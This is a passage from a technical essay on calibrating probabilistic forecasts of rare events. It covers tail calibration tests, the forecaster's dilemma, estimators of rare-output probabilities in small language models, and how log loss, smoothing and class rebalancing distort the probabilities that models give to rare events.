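Another of their examples is calibrated overall but not in the tail. Outcomes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and issues a uniform distribution either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. With the first forecast, the outcome always lands in the upper half of the predicted distribution, so the PIT values are uniform between 0.5 and 1. With the second, they are uniform between 0 and 0.5. Together they form a flat histogram, and every central interval has the right coverage.

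The two forecasts assign probabilities of 5% and 55% to outcomes above 0.9, for an average of 30%. These outcomes happen only 10% of the time, so the occurrence ratio is one third (10%/30%). At a threshold of 0.99, the ratio falls to 0.04 because the average forecast is still 25.5% while the true frequency is 1%.

A forecast can also be calibrated above some level but not below it. Auto-calibration is strict enough to imply calibration in the tail, but the climatological forecaster also passes the tail tests, even though it ignores the details of each case. To detect this failure, Allen and colleagues repeat the tests within groups of cases that share a known feature, though each group then contains fewer extremes.

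### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts of extremes only on the cases in which an extreme occurred favours people who always predict extremes. In the paper's simulation, the outcome is normal with variance 2/3 around a mean that varies from case to case, so that overall the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knows the mean and issues the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues the standard normal. The "extremist" knows the mean and deliberately adds 2.5 to it. The table gives average scores, where lower is better, first over all 10,000 cases and then over only the cases with outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%.

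| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log score, all cases | CRPS, extremes only | Log score, extremes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. Both scores are proper when all cases are scored, but selecting cases by outcome makes the scores improper. Every selected case has an outcome above 1.64, so a forecaster scores best by issuing the distribution of outcomes above 1.64, however unlikely such an outcome is. If a town scored its flood forecasts only after floods, a forecaster who believed the chance of a flood was 1% would score best by forecasting 100%.

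Selecting cases by their outcome also makes good forecasters look bad. When the outcome in the simulation is 2, the perfect forecaster's central prediction averages only 0.67, because outcomes that high are usually partly due to luck. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted it. Across the days that prompt this question, even calibrated sales forecasts will look too low. The effect is weaker when outcomes are highly predictable. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scores best even on extreme outcomes if the known mean explains nearly all of the variation.

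Testers can avoid the dilemma by fixing the threshold in advance and counting every case, including those in which nothing extreme happened. The occurrence ratio includes every case through its denominator, so if someone always forecasts disaster, the number of forecast events becomes huge and the ratio falls towards zero. Fixing the threshold in advance also stops testers from placing it just below a record value, which would inflate the ratio. Testers can also safely group cases by forecast instead of by outcome, because forecasts that are calibrated conditional on the forecast issued remain calibrated within such groups.

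The excess PIT uses only cases above the threshold, so it should be reported with the occurrence ratio. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for uniform excess PIT values alone. Those values became more uniform, but the models got much worse on every other measure.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the CRPS restricted to thresholds from $t$ upwards:

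$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_t^\infty \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz.$$

*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) explains the threshold-weighted CRPS as the ordinary CRPS after moving all the predicted probability below $t$ onto $t$. How the forecast distributes probability below the threshold then doesn't affect the score.

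If the outcome and the whole forecast are below $t$, the penalty is zero. If the outcome is below $t$ but the forecast puts some probability above it, the forecast is penalized for a false alarm. Scoring only the extremes omits this penalty, and including it restores the right ranking in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With $t = 1.64$, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

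The twCRPS is proper, but it is still an average, so Brehmer and Strokorb's result applies to it. It also squares probabilities that are already small, so Model C, which puts 0.4% of its probability above 10, is penalized only about 0.0002 per case at a threshold of 10. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two forecasts than for deciding whether either is calibrated. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) cites it when calling a neural weather ensemble trustworthy for extreme temperatures, but a score of this kind cannot establish that.

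Focusing on the tail doesn't always make two forecasts easier to tell apart. Lerch and colleagues compared a standard normal, which was the true distribution, with a Student *t* distribution that had the same variance but fatter tails. They set the sample size so that five outcomes were expected beyond the threshold. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests with the ordinary log score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests with weighted scores. Theory predicts something like this when one of the two forecasts is the truth, because the most powerful test then compares the log probabilities that the two forecasts assigned to all of the data.

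### Training models for tail calibration

Wessel and colleagues used these measures to train models as well as to test them. They first trained three kinds of model, two of them neural networks, on the CRPS to correct physics-based forecasts of UK wind speeds. None was tail calibrated at a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceed. More flexible models didn't solve the problem.

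They then added a penalty to the training objective. One version used the twCRPS, and another used a direct measure of tail miscalibration that combines the occurrence ratio with the excess PIT values. For the simplest model, which always predicts a normal distribution cut off at zero, the results relative to plain CRPS training were:

| Added penalty | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
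|---|---|---|---|
| twCRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Tail miscalibration | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |

Overall miscalibration started from a low level, so the absolute increase is smaller than the 187% figure suggests. Even so, the twCRPS penalty achieved most of the improvement with a small fraction of that increase. The trade-off arises because a truncated normal distribution can't match both the centre and the tail of the real wind speed distribution. There is no trade-off when a model can represent the true distribution, because the true distribution minimises all of these objectives.

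Another option is to correct the tail after training. Standard recalibration, which only makes the PIT values uniform, can leave the extremes miscalibrated. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide possible outcomes into intervals, such as negative and positive electricity prices. They recalibrate the forecast's shape within each interval, then rescale each interval's probability to match how often outcomes fall in it. The corrected forecasts were much better calibrated for negative prices, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method needs enough past outcomes in every interval to learn the correction, and these are hardest to get in a far tail.

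### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model gives an event a 0.2% chance in each of 10,000 independent cases, but the event happens 0.1% of the time. The model forecasts 20 events, and about 10 will happen, typically give or take 3. If the forecasts were right, 11 or fewer events would occur only about 2% of the time. A tester who treats 11 or fewer as evidence of over-forecasting will catch the error in about 70% of such samples.

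Suppose a model gives each case a 0.2% chance of an event whose true rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 cases, the model forecasts 2 events. Even if that forecast were correct, there would be a 14% chance of seeing none, so no result could be convincing evidence of over-forecasting. In 100,000 cases, the model forecasts 200 events and about 100 occur, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The precision of a measured event frequency depends on the number of events observed, because the relative uncertainty in a count of $k$ independent events is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is about 32% for ten events and 10% for a hundred. Observing a hundred occurrences of a one-in-a-million event takes about 100 million cases. If the event never happens in $n$ cases, the tester can rule out frequencies above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which for 10,000 cases is 0.03%. Testing the predicted severity of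 events is harder still, because ten exceedances provide only ten excess PIT values.

Correlated cases contain less evidence. Suppose the 10,000 cases come from 100 weather stations on 100 days, and whether the event happens at one station has a correlation of 0.1 with whether it happens at another on the same day. The variance of the count is then larger by a factor of

$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.1 = 10.9,$$

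so the data are worth about 920 independent cases. That puts the tester back in the hopeless situation, despite a correlation that sounds negligible.

Published tests don't always account for dependence between cases. Allen and colleagues tested the occurrence ratio on 81,548 rainfall forecasts, which came from 112 stations over about 730 days. Their binomial test assumes the cases are independent, but one storm can bring rain to many stations, so the p-values are probably too small.

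Language models offer far more cases, because each next-token prediction is one. A tester can add up the probability that a model gave to tokens it rated below, say, one in 10,000, and compare the total with the number of times such a token came next. This method groups tokens by forecast, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. But tokens from one document are correlated, and a document in an unusual style can contain many of the low-probability tokens that occurred.

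### Probabilities too small to sample

Counting occurrences becomes impractical when an event's probability is as low as one in a hundred million. Researchers have studied this problem in language models by estimating how often a model would produce a certain output on random inputs, a task they call low-probability estimation. An estimator is accurate if its estimates match how often the model actually produces the output. Judging whether the model *should* produce it that often requires outside data.

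Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimators of rare-output probabilities against values found by brute force. They used transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. Each model read a string of randomly chosen tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and output the next token it rated highest. For each of eight kinds of random input, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ strings, about 4.3 billion, and picked 256 target tokens whose output frequencies were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The estimators were limited to $2^{16}$ runs, about 65,000. With that many runs, plain sampling would find a token of probability $10^{-7}$ less than 1% of the time, and would otherwise estimate its probability as zero.

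One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the target token more likely, then weights the results to correct for the alteration. If the altered distribution produces an input 1,000 times as often as the original, an occurrence of the target token on that input counts as 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton tested two versions, which use the model's gradients to decide how to alter the inputs. Both give an estimate of zero if they find no input that produces the target token.

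Finding an input that produces a particular output can be impossible even when the probability of that output is easy to work out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies a similar idea to the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. It works as follows:

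1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the vector of activations just before the output layer.
2. Split each vector into a part along one direction, chosen for its relevance to the target token, and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives $n^2$ artificial vectors.
4. Report the share of artificial vectors for which the model would output the target.

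Pairing the two parts across $2^{16}$ runs yields $2^{32}$ combinations, enough to estimate probabilities of $10^{-9}$, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The combinations are valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose each part is unusually large in one input out of 1,000, but never both in the same input, and the target token appears only when both are large. The true probability is zero, but QLD pairs large values from different inputs and estimates one in a million.

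The independence assumption does seem to cause errors in real models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark and found that QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to extreme values in the activations that remain dependent after the split. Their own estimator starts with a population of simulated activations. At each stage, it keeps those closest to producing the target and replenishes the population from them, until the target appears. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so thirty stages that each keep half would give about $10^{-9}$. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered from token to token. A weakness is that it draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any possible input.

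### Choosing a penalty for wrong estimates

Squared error is useless for comparing these estimators, because every error on a probability of $10^{-9}$ is tiny unless the estimate is absurdly high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

This scoring rule is proper, but it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returns zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. After this adjustment, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a simple method that fits a normal distribution to the model's output scores. The simple method was barely better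 than guessing the same number for every token.

Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The curve can also remove a consistent bias, so the ranking partly reflects how good the estimators would be after correction.

Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no such adjustment:

$$\int_p^q \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

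The integral adds up the distance from the true probability at each point between it and the estimate, with more weight on smaller probabilities. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. When averaging over many tokens, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$, so that a tenfold overestimate adds nearly the same loss for a token with probability $10^{-9}$ as for one with probability $10^{-5}$.

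The exponent $\alpha$ sets which kind of error costs more. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the weighted losses for a tenfold error are:

| $\alpha$ | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The best estimator depends on the choice of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the staged method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD beat the staged method because it tended to overestimate and so avoided the heavier penalty on underestimates. The loss is proper at every $\alpha$, so changing $\alpha$ can only reorder imperfect estimators. Someone who sees only QLD's lower loss could easily miss that its estimates were systematically too high.

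This loss still penalizes a zero estimate heavily. For a true probability of $10^{-7}$ and the values of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used, the loss is about 330 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and about 300,000 at $\alpha = 2$, so a few zeros can dominate an average. They report that the rankings held when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

The benchmark's ground-truth probabilities are also estimated by counting. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ is expected to appear only about four times in $2^{32}$ runs, so its estimated probability has a relative uncertainty of about 48%. This makes the losses on the rarest tokens noisy, but the estimators' own errors vary far more from token to token, often by factors of ten or more.

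These results all concern single tokens, tiny models and inputs whose tokens are random and independent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole passages. It estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories produces 100-token continuations of a fixed opening with extreme properties, such as a reading level suited to university students. The sampler repeatedly cuts a passage at some point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme passages. Reweighting the passages, as in importance sampling, then recovers the probabilities under the original model.

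## Why training can put too much probability on rare events

Explanations of why models give rare events too much probability usually start with log loss. Putting a little probability on outcomes that never happen barely raises the loss, while putting almost none on an outcome that does happen can raise it without limit. But log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that matched the true distribution could not lower its expected loss by giving rare events extra probability. A full explanation also has to cover why the model doesn't match the true distribution, and some of the likely reasons would make it give rare events too little probability instead.

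### What log loss charges for waste

A model's expected log loss rises only slightly when it puts a little probability on impossible outcomes, as in the earlier example of Model C, the mixture with the flat floor. If a model moves 1% of its probability onto impossible outcomes and keeps the rest in the true proportions, its expected log loss rises by only about 0.010 nats, whether that 1% is on one outcome or spread over a billion.

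Now suppose the model gives probability $q$ to an event whose true probability is $p$, and again keeps everything else in proportion. The expected loss rises by

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $q = 10^{-9}$, the added loss is about 0.013 nats. Neglecting a single event that happens once in a thousand cases increases the expected loss more than putting 1% of all the probability on events that never happen, and the increase grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

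For moderate errors, this asymmetry runs the other way. Giving the same event ten times its true probability raises the expected log loss by 0.0067 nats, while giving it a tenth of its true probability raises the loss by only 0.0014. An underestimate has to be off by a factor of about 2,300 to raise the loss as much as a tenfold overestimate. So log loss heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities for events that happen, but it doesn't reward inflated probabilities in general.

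Training favors spreading probability across rare events when a model can't distinguish the real ones from those that never happen. Suppose ten of 100 candidate events each have probability 0.001 and the other ninety never happen. A model that can't distinguish them minimizes its expected log loss by giving each one 0.0001. Its loss is then 0.023 nats higher than that of a model that gives every event its true probability, whereas giving all 100 a probability of $10^{-9}$ would make it 0.128 nats higher. The model's forecast for the whole group is 1%, which matches the true total. Yet 0.9 percentage points of that total are off-support mass, assigned to events that never happen, and the model under-forecasts every real event tenfold. The language models that LeBrun and colleagues trained made both kinds of error.

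A model that is too simple to match the true distribution can also put too much probability on rare events. Suppose the true distribution is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −4 and 4. The single normal distribution with the lowest expected log loss has mean 0 and variance 17, because it has to spread across both peaks. It gives 19% of its probability to values between −1 and 1, where only about 0.1% of outcomes fall.

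### Language models as smoothed distributions

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) apply the hedging argument to text in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They argue that to get a low loss on new text, a language model must either learn which words are impossible in each context, which is difficult because language is complicated, or keep some probability on every word. They suggest that training practice also encourages this hedging, since many language models are trained on each document only once, so every update comes from text that is new to the model.

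They idealise a language model's next-word distribution as a mixture,

$$P_\theta(x) = \lambda P^*(x) + (1-\lambda)\,Q(x),$$

where $P^*$ is the true distribution, $Q$ is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, and $\lambda$ depends on the context. They make these assumptions:

- With a vocabulary of $V$ words, $Q$ gives every word a probability between $(1-\delta)/V$ and $(1+\delta)/V$, for some constant $\delta$.
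- In every context, $\lambda$ is at least some constant near 1, such as 0.8.
- The smoothing weight $1-\lambda$ is at most $V\alpha e^{-h}/(1+\delta)$, where $h$ is the entropy of the true next-word distribution and $\alpha$ is a constant. The limit is therefore tighter in contexts where many different words could come next.

With 50,000 words and $\lambda = 0.8$, each impossible word gets a probability of only about 0.000004, but together these words can get almost 20%. Even if impossible words get only 1% of the probability at each step, 63% of 100-word passages will contain at least one.

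One such word can also spoil the text after it. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what came after the previous four words in its training text. When the model is mixed with a uniform distribution, it produces nonsense as soon as it samples a word that never followed the previous four in training. The next context then never occurred in training either, so the next word comes from the uniform distribution alone.

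Hewitt and colleagues say their most tenuous assumption is probably that models estimate high-entropy contexts better. They argue that contexts such as a sentence starting with "The" have high entropy because the training text contains many different continuations of them. That seems right for common words, but less so for an unusual first name, which many surnames could follow but which may appear only twice in the training text.

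For rare events, the assumption that $Q$ is nearly uniform matters more. If it holds, smoothing raises the probability of every word whose true probability is below about $1/V$ and lowers the probability of every word above that. With 50,000 words and 1% smoothing, a genuine word with a true probability of one in ten million gets about three times that probability. This prediction fits poorly with the shortfall that LeBrun and colleagues found for rare sentences. The shortfall doesn't cleanly refute it, though, because smoothing also takes up to 1% from the probability of each ordinary word, so a sentence of twenty such words can lose about 18% of its probability.

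Real networks probably concentrate wasted probability on plausible mistakes rather than spreading it uniformly. Hewitt and colleagues note that networks generalise between similar words, for instance by assigning probability to "home" where they have seen "house". Similarly, after "The capital of Australia is", a model would presumably waste more probability on "Sydney" than on "of". This weakens the case for removing off-support mass by deleting all words below some probability, which is how Hewitt and colleagues use their model, because a plausible mistake can have a higher probability than a rare but correct word.

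### Events seen once or never

How much probability should a model keep for things that it has never seen? Raw frequencies give them none. The classic answer is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, study when it works. For a sample of $n$ independent draws, it estimates the total probability of all items that appeared exactly $r$ times as

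$$\frac{(r+1)\,K_{r+1}}{n},$$

where $K_{r+1}$ is the number of different items that appeared $r+1$ times. For unseen items, $r = 0$ and the estimate is $K_1/n$, the share of the sample made up of items that appeared once. To see why, remove one draw at random and ask whether it is new compared with the others. It is new exactly when its item appeared once in the full sample. Good showed that the estimator's bias is at most $1/n$, whatever the distribution.

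Suppose that in a text sample of 10,000 words, 600 different words appear once and 100 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next word is new is 6%. The once-seen words also make up 6% of the sample, but their estimated total probability is only $2 \times 100/10{,}000$, or 2%. A model that reproduces the sample's frequencies therefore gives once-seen words three times their estimated probability and gives unseen words zero probability.

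The error follows a simple rule when the data follow a power law, meaning that the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $1/i^a$. Ohannessian and Dahleh's results imply that in a large sample, items that appeared $r$ times have an average probability of about

$$\frac{r - 1/a}{n}$$

instead of $r/n$. For once-seen items, raw frequencies are 3 times too high if $a = 1.5$ and 11 times too high if $a = 1.1$. Language modellers had already found by trial and error that subtracting a constant from every count works well, a method called absolute discounting, and this result gives the constant a meaning.

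Cao and colleagues use once-seen items to predict how fast a language model's errors should shrink with more data. In their simplified setting, a model memorises $m$ tokens drawn independently from a power law and generates text by picking from them at random. If it picks a token that it saw only once, it "derails" and produces high-entropy text from then on. For large $m$ and an unlimited vocabulary, the expected chance of picking a once-seen token at each step is

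$$C_a\, m^{1/a - 1},$$

where $C_a$ depends only on $a$. Ten times as much data cuts this chance to about 46% of its former value if $a = 1.5$, but only to 81% if $a = 1.1$. Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data in the first case and $10^{11}$ times as much in the second. Progress is slow because a larger sample also turns up more rare items. In simulations with a finite vocabulary, Cao and colleagues found slightly faster declines than the formula gives, and the formula held roughly until the sample was a third of the size of the vocabulary.

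Real language models train on far more tokens than their vocabularies contain, so single tokens can't be the relevant items. Cao and colleagues assume that the frequencies of ideas expressed in text are also heavy-tailed, and that new ideas keep appearing only once in the training data. This assumption is a guess, but the exponents they measured in real language models were fairly close to the predicted ones.

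The slow decline is only partly the model's fault. By the Good–Turing argument, the share of items seen once also estimates how often the next real item will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about that much probability for unseen items, but it is hard to know which ones should receive it. If the model reserves 6% for unseen sentences and spreads it evenly over candidates of which half are genuine, then 3% becomes off-support mass and the genuine candidates get half of what they should. The training loss does little to fix this, because likelihood on familiar data gives almost no information about how a model treats unfamiliar data.

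The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws, but words in a document are not independent. Ohannessian and Dahleh also show that when the tail is light, the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 as the sample grows. In their counterexample, each item's probability is a small fixed fraction of the previous one's. There are then arbitrarily large sample sizes at which there is a substantial chance that no item appears exactly once. When that happens, the estimated probability of unseen items is zero, although the true probability is positive.

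### Reweighting rare cases

Sometimes the excess is deliberate. Developers who want a model to pay attention to rare cases often duplicate those cases, discard common ones, or multiply the loss on rare cases by a weight $w$. If an event has true probability $p$ for a given input, the weighted log loss is lowest at the probability $q$ for which

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The model's odds are $w$ times the true odds. With a weighting of 99 to 1 ($w = 99$), a true probability of 0.1% becomes 9%, 1% becomes 50%, and 10% becomes 92%. The order of the forecasts doesn't change, so a test of how well the model ranks cases can't detect the error.

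van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on simulated patients. They fitted logistic regressions, with 3 to 24 predictors, to training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, and repeated each scenario 2,000 times. Before fitting, they either left the data alone or balanced them to equal numbers of events and non-events in one of three ways: discarding non-events, duplicating events, or creating synthetic events by interpolating between real ones (a method called SMOTE). Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every forecast's log-odds to make the forecasts right on average. A negative intercept means over-forecasting.

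Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, they were −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the event, so the forecast odds were at least 90 times too high. The formula gives $-\ln 99$, or −4.6. Balancing also did not improve ranking. It helped the models flag more of the patients who had the event, but lowering the threshold for flagging had a similar effect without changing the probabilities.

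In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten real clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. Balancing barely changed ranking but raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The table compares the intercepts of four of their models with the intercept that the odds formula predicts after balancing.

| Task and model | Share with the event | Predicted intercept | Original data | Common cases discarded | Rare cases duplicated |
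|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

The agreement is close except in the last cell. A flexible model may memorize the duplicated patients without raising its forecasts much for new patients who resemble them. Some other models also departed from the formula. When boosted trees were used to predict low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, discarding common cases gave an intercept of −1.02, less than half the size the formula predicts.

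Developers who know $w$ can undo the distortion by dividing the odds by $w$. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues brought nearly all the median intercepts back to zero with a similar shift. But in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) ran simulations with six algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, and found that recalibration couldn't always repair the over-forecasting. A single shift of the log-odds can't correct the forecasts if balancing has also changed how much they vary from patient to patient. In every scenario, models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as those trained with it.

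Reweighting can also affect networks that predict whole distributions. In *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) forecast series that build up like price bubbles and then collapse. From an extreme value, such a series tends either to keep climbing or to fall back, so the true forecast distribution can have two peaks. Dumitrescu and colleagues gave extra weight to training cases that start from an extreme value, in inverse proportion to their frequency. If these cases make up 5% of the data, each counts 20 times as much as an ordinary case.

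According to Dumitrescu and colleagues, this makes the network overestimate extreme events for all inputs, so they recalibrate it on separate data. They recalibrate every method they compare in the same way, so their results don't isolate the size of the distortion. The odds formula doesn't predict the distortion, because the weights depend on the current value of the series and not on the outcome. For any given current value, all possible outcomes carry the same weight, so the distribution with the lowest expected loss stays the same. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data would still learn that distribution. The distortion has to come from a network that trades off accuracy between inputs, so that what it learned about bubbles affects its forecasts for calm periods.

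### Overfitting and thin tails

Small samples tend to make predicted distributions too narrow. If someone fits a normal distribution to five draws by minimising log loss, its 90% interval contains only about 75% of new draws on average. With twenty draws, the figure is about 87%. The fitted variance is too small on average because the fitted mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, and the interval also doesn't account for the error in the fitted mean.

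The clinical simulations show a similar effect on event probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration slope, which is below 1 when forecasts are too extreme. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and forecasts of 1% are correct. Events forecast at 0.1% then happen about 0.16% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happen about 6.4% of the time. The model's forecasts are too low below 1% and too high above it.

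Ordinary logistic regression had median slopes below 1 even on unbalanced data, and balancing lowered them further. In the hardest scenario, discarding non-events left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, and the model had 24 predictors. With so few patients, a combination of predictors can separate the two groups perfectly. The training loss then keeps falling as the forecasts approach 0% and 100%, so the fitting procedure never converges. Balancing can therefore make a model's forecasts both too high on average and too extreme.

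Whether hedging or overfitting has the stronger effect depends largely on how the network is trained. A network that passes many times over a small dataset can lower its loss by memorising the data, and hedging does not lower the loss on memorised examples. Hewitt and colleagues' argument applies to models trained on each example only once. Later stages of training can also reverse the direction of the error, as Cao and colleagues found when the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy.

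The shape of the model also matters. Dumitrescu and colleagues point out that a mixture of normal distributions has tails no fatter than those of its widest component, however well the network fits the centre. Suppose the true distribution is a Student *t* with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than a normal. The normal distribution with the lowest expected log loss has the right variance, but it gives values more than 10 from zero a probability of less than one in 100 million, when the true probability is about 0.2%. In the two-humped example, the same fitting procedure put far too much probability in the gap between the humps, so a model that is too simple can put either too little or too much probability on rare events.

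Dumitrescu and colleagues gave their network fatter-tailed components for this reason. In one test, they used a process whose true forecast distribution has an exact formula. For forecasts one step ahead from extreme values, their network's KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.38, compared with 3.0 to 18.9 for four methods without neural networks. KL divergence gets this large mainly when a method gives very little probability to outcomes that do happen, so those four methods probably gave too little probability to some outcomes that follow extreme values.

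### Probability as a response to ignorance

Giving some probability to events that never happen may be the right response to limited evidence. For example, a Bayesian learner might start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for an event. After 1,000 cases without the event, the learner gives it a probability of 1 in 1,002 in the next case. If the event is impossible, this probability is off-support mass, and more data will shrink it but never remove it.

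The learner is nevertheless calibrated if the true probabilities are distributed as its starting belief assumes. If many events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, then among those that fail to happen in their first 1,000 cases, about 1 in 1,002 will happen in the next case. Learners with other starting beliefs are calibrated in the same sense, because a Bayesian forecast is an average of the possible true probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data.

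So off-support mass alone doesn't show that a model learned badly. Giving 0.0001 to each of 100 candidate events was the best possible forecast without knowing which ten were real. Such mass can still cause harm, because an optimizer that searches a model's outputs for extreme values can find it. The forecasts are also justified only if the model's prior matches the world. If just one of the 100 candidates were real, the same forecasts would be ten times too high for the group, and a test with enough cases could show the error.

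The sample of 10,000 words gives a more extreme example. Suppose the language has 50,000 words and a Bayesian learner starts by treating every possible distribution over them as equally plausible. Its forecasts then amount to adding one to every word's count. The 49,100 unseen words get a total probability of 82%, while the Good–Turing estimate is 6%. The learner is coherent, but it predicts that about 820 of the next 1,000 words will be ones it hasn't seen, when only about 60 will be. Ohannessian and Dahleh describe a better prior, used by Yee Whye Teh, that favours heavy-tailed distributions. It leads to much the same discounting of counts that language modellers had found by trial and error.

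## Experiments in which the true probabilities are known

The most direct way to find a model's errors is to train it on data from a source whose probabilities researchers can compute. They can then compare each predicted probability with the true one, even for events whose probabilities are far too small to estimate by counting. But the source has to be artificial, so the results may not carry over to real data.

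### An artificial language

LeBrun and colleagues built such a source for text. They trained GPT2-medium, a transformer language model, from random starting weights on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and treated the trained network as the definition of a new language. Any text sampled from it counts as a genuine sentence, and multiplying the network's token probabilities gives the sentence's true probability. One sample, "anticipating experience", has a log probability of −21.7, or a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.85, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely, to bring the language's entropy closer to that of natural language.

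They then trained new models on 1 million of these sentences. The models were an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) and two sizes of GPT-2. They scored each model on 500,000 other sentences from the same language, using

$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{true}}(x).$$

An error of −2.3 means the model gave the sentence a tenth of its true probability. The task should be easier than learning English, because the language came from a GPT-2 model and another of the same size could in principle match it exactly.

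### Genuine sentences got too little probability

All the models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the shortfall was largest for the rarest ones. GPT2-medium did only slightly better than GPT2-small. Models pretrained on ordinary web text before training on the artificial language made the same kind of error.

The average error over sentences drawn from the true distribution had to be negative, because it equals minus the KL divergence, which is negative for every imperfect model. It can be negative even when the model gives genuine sentences the right total probability. Suppose two sentences are equally likely, and a model gives one of them a tenth of its true probability and the other 1.9 times its true probability. The total is right, but the average error is −0.83. The more informative findings are how the error varies with a sentence's rarity, how it changes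 with training, and which strings get too much probability.

Rarer sentences are usually longer, but the accumulation of small errors over more tokens explains at most part of their larger errors. LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by sentence length and found that the actual errors on long sentences were larger than this product.

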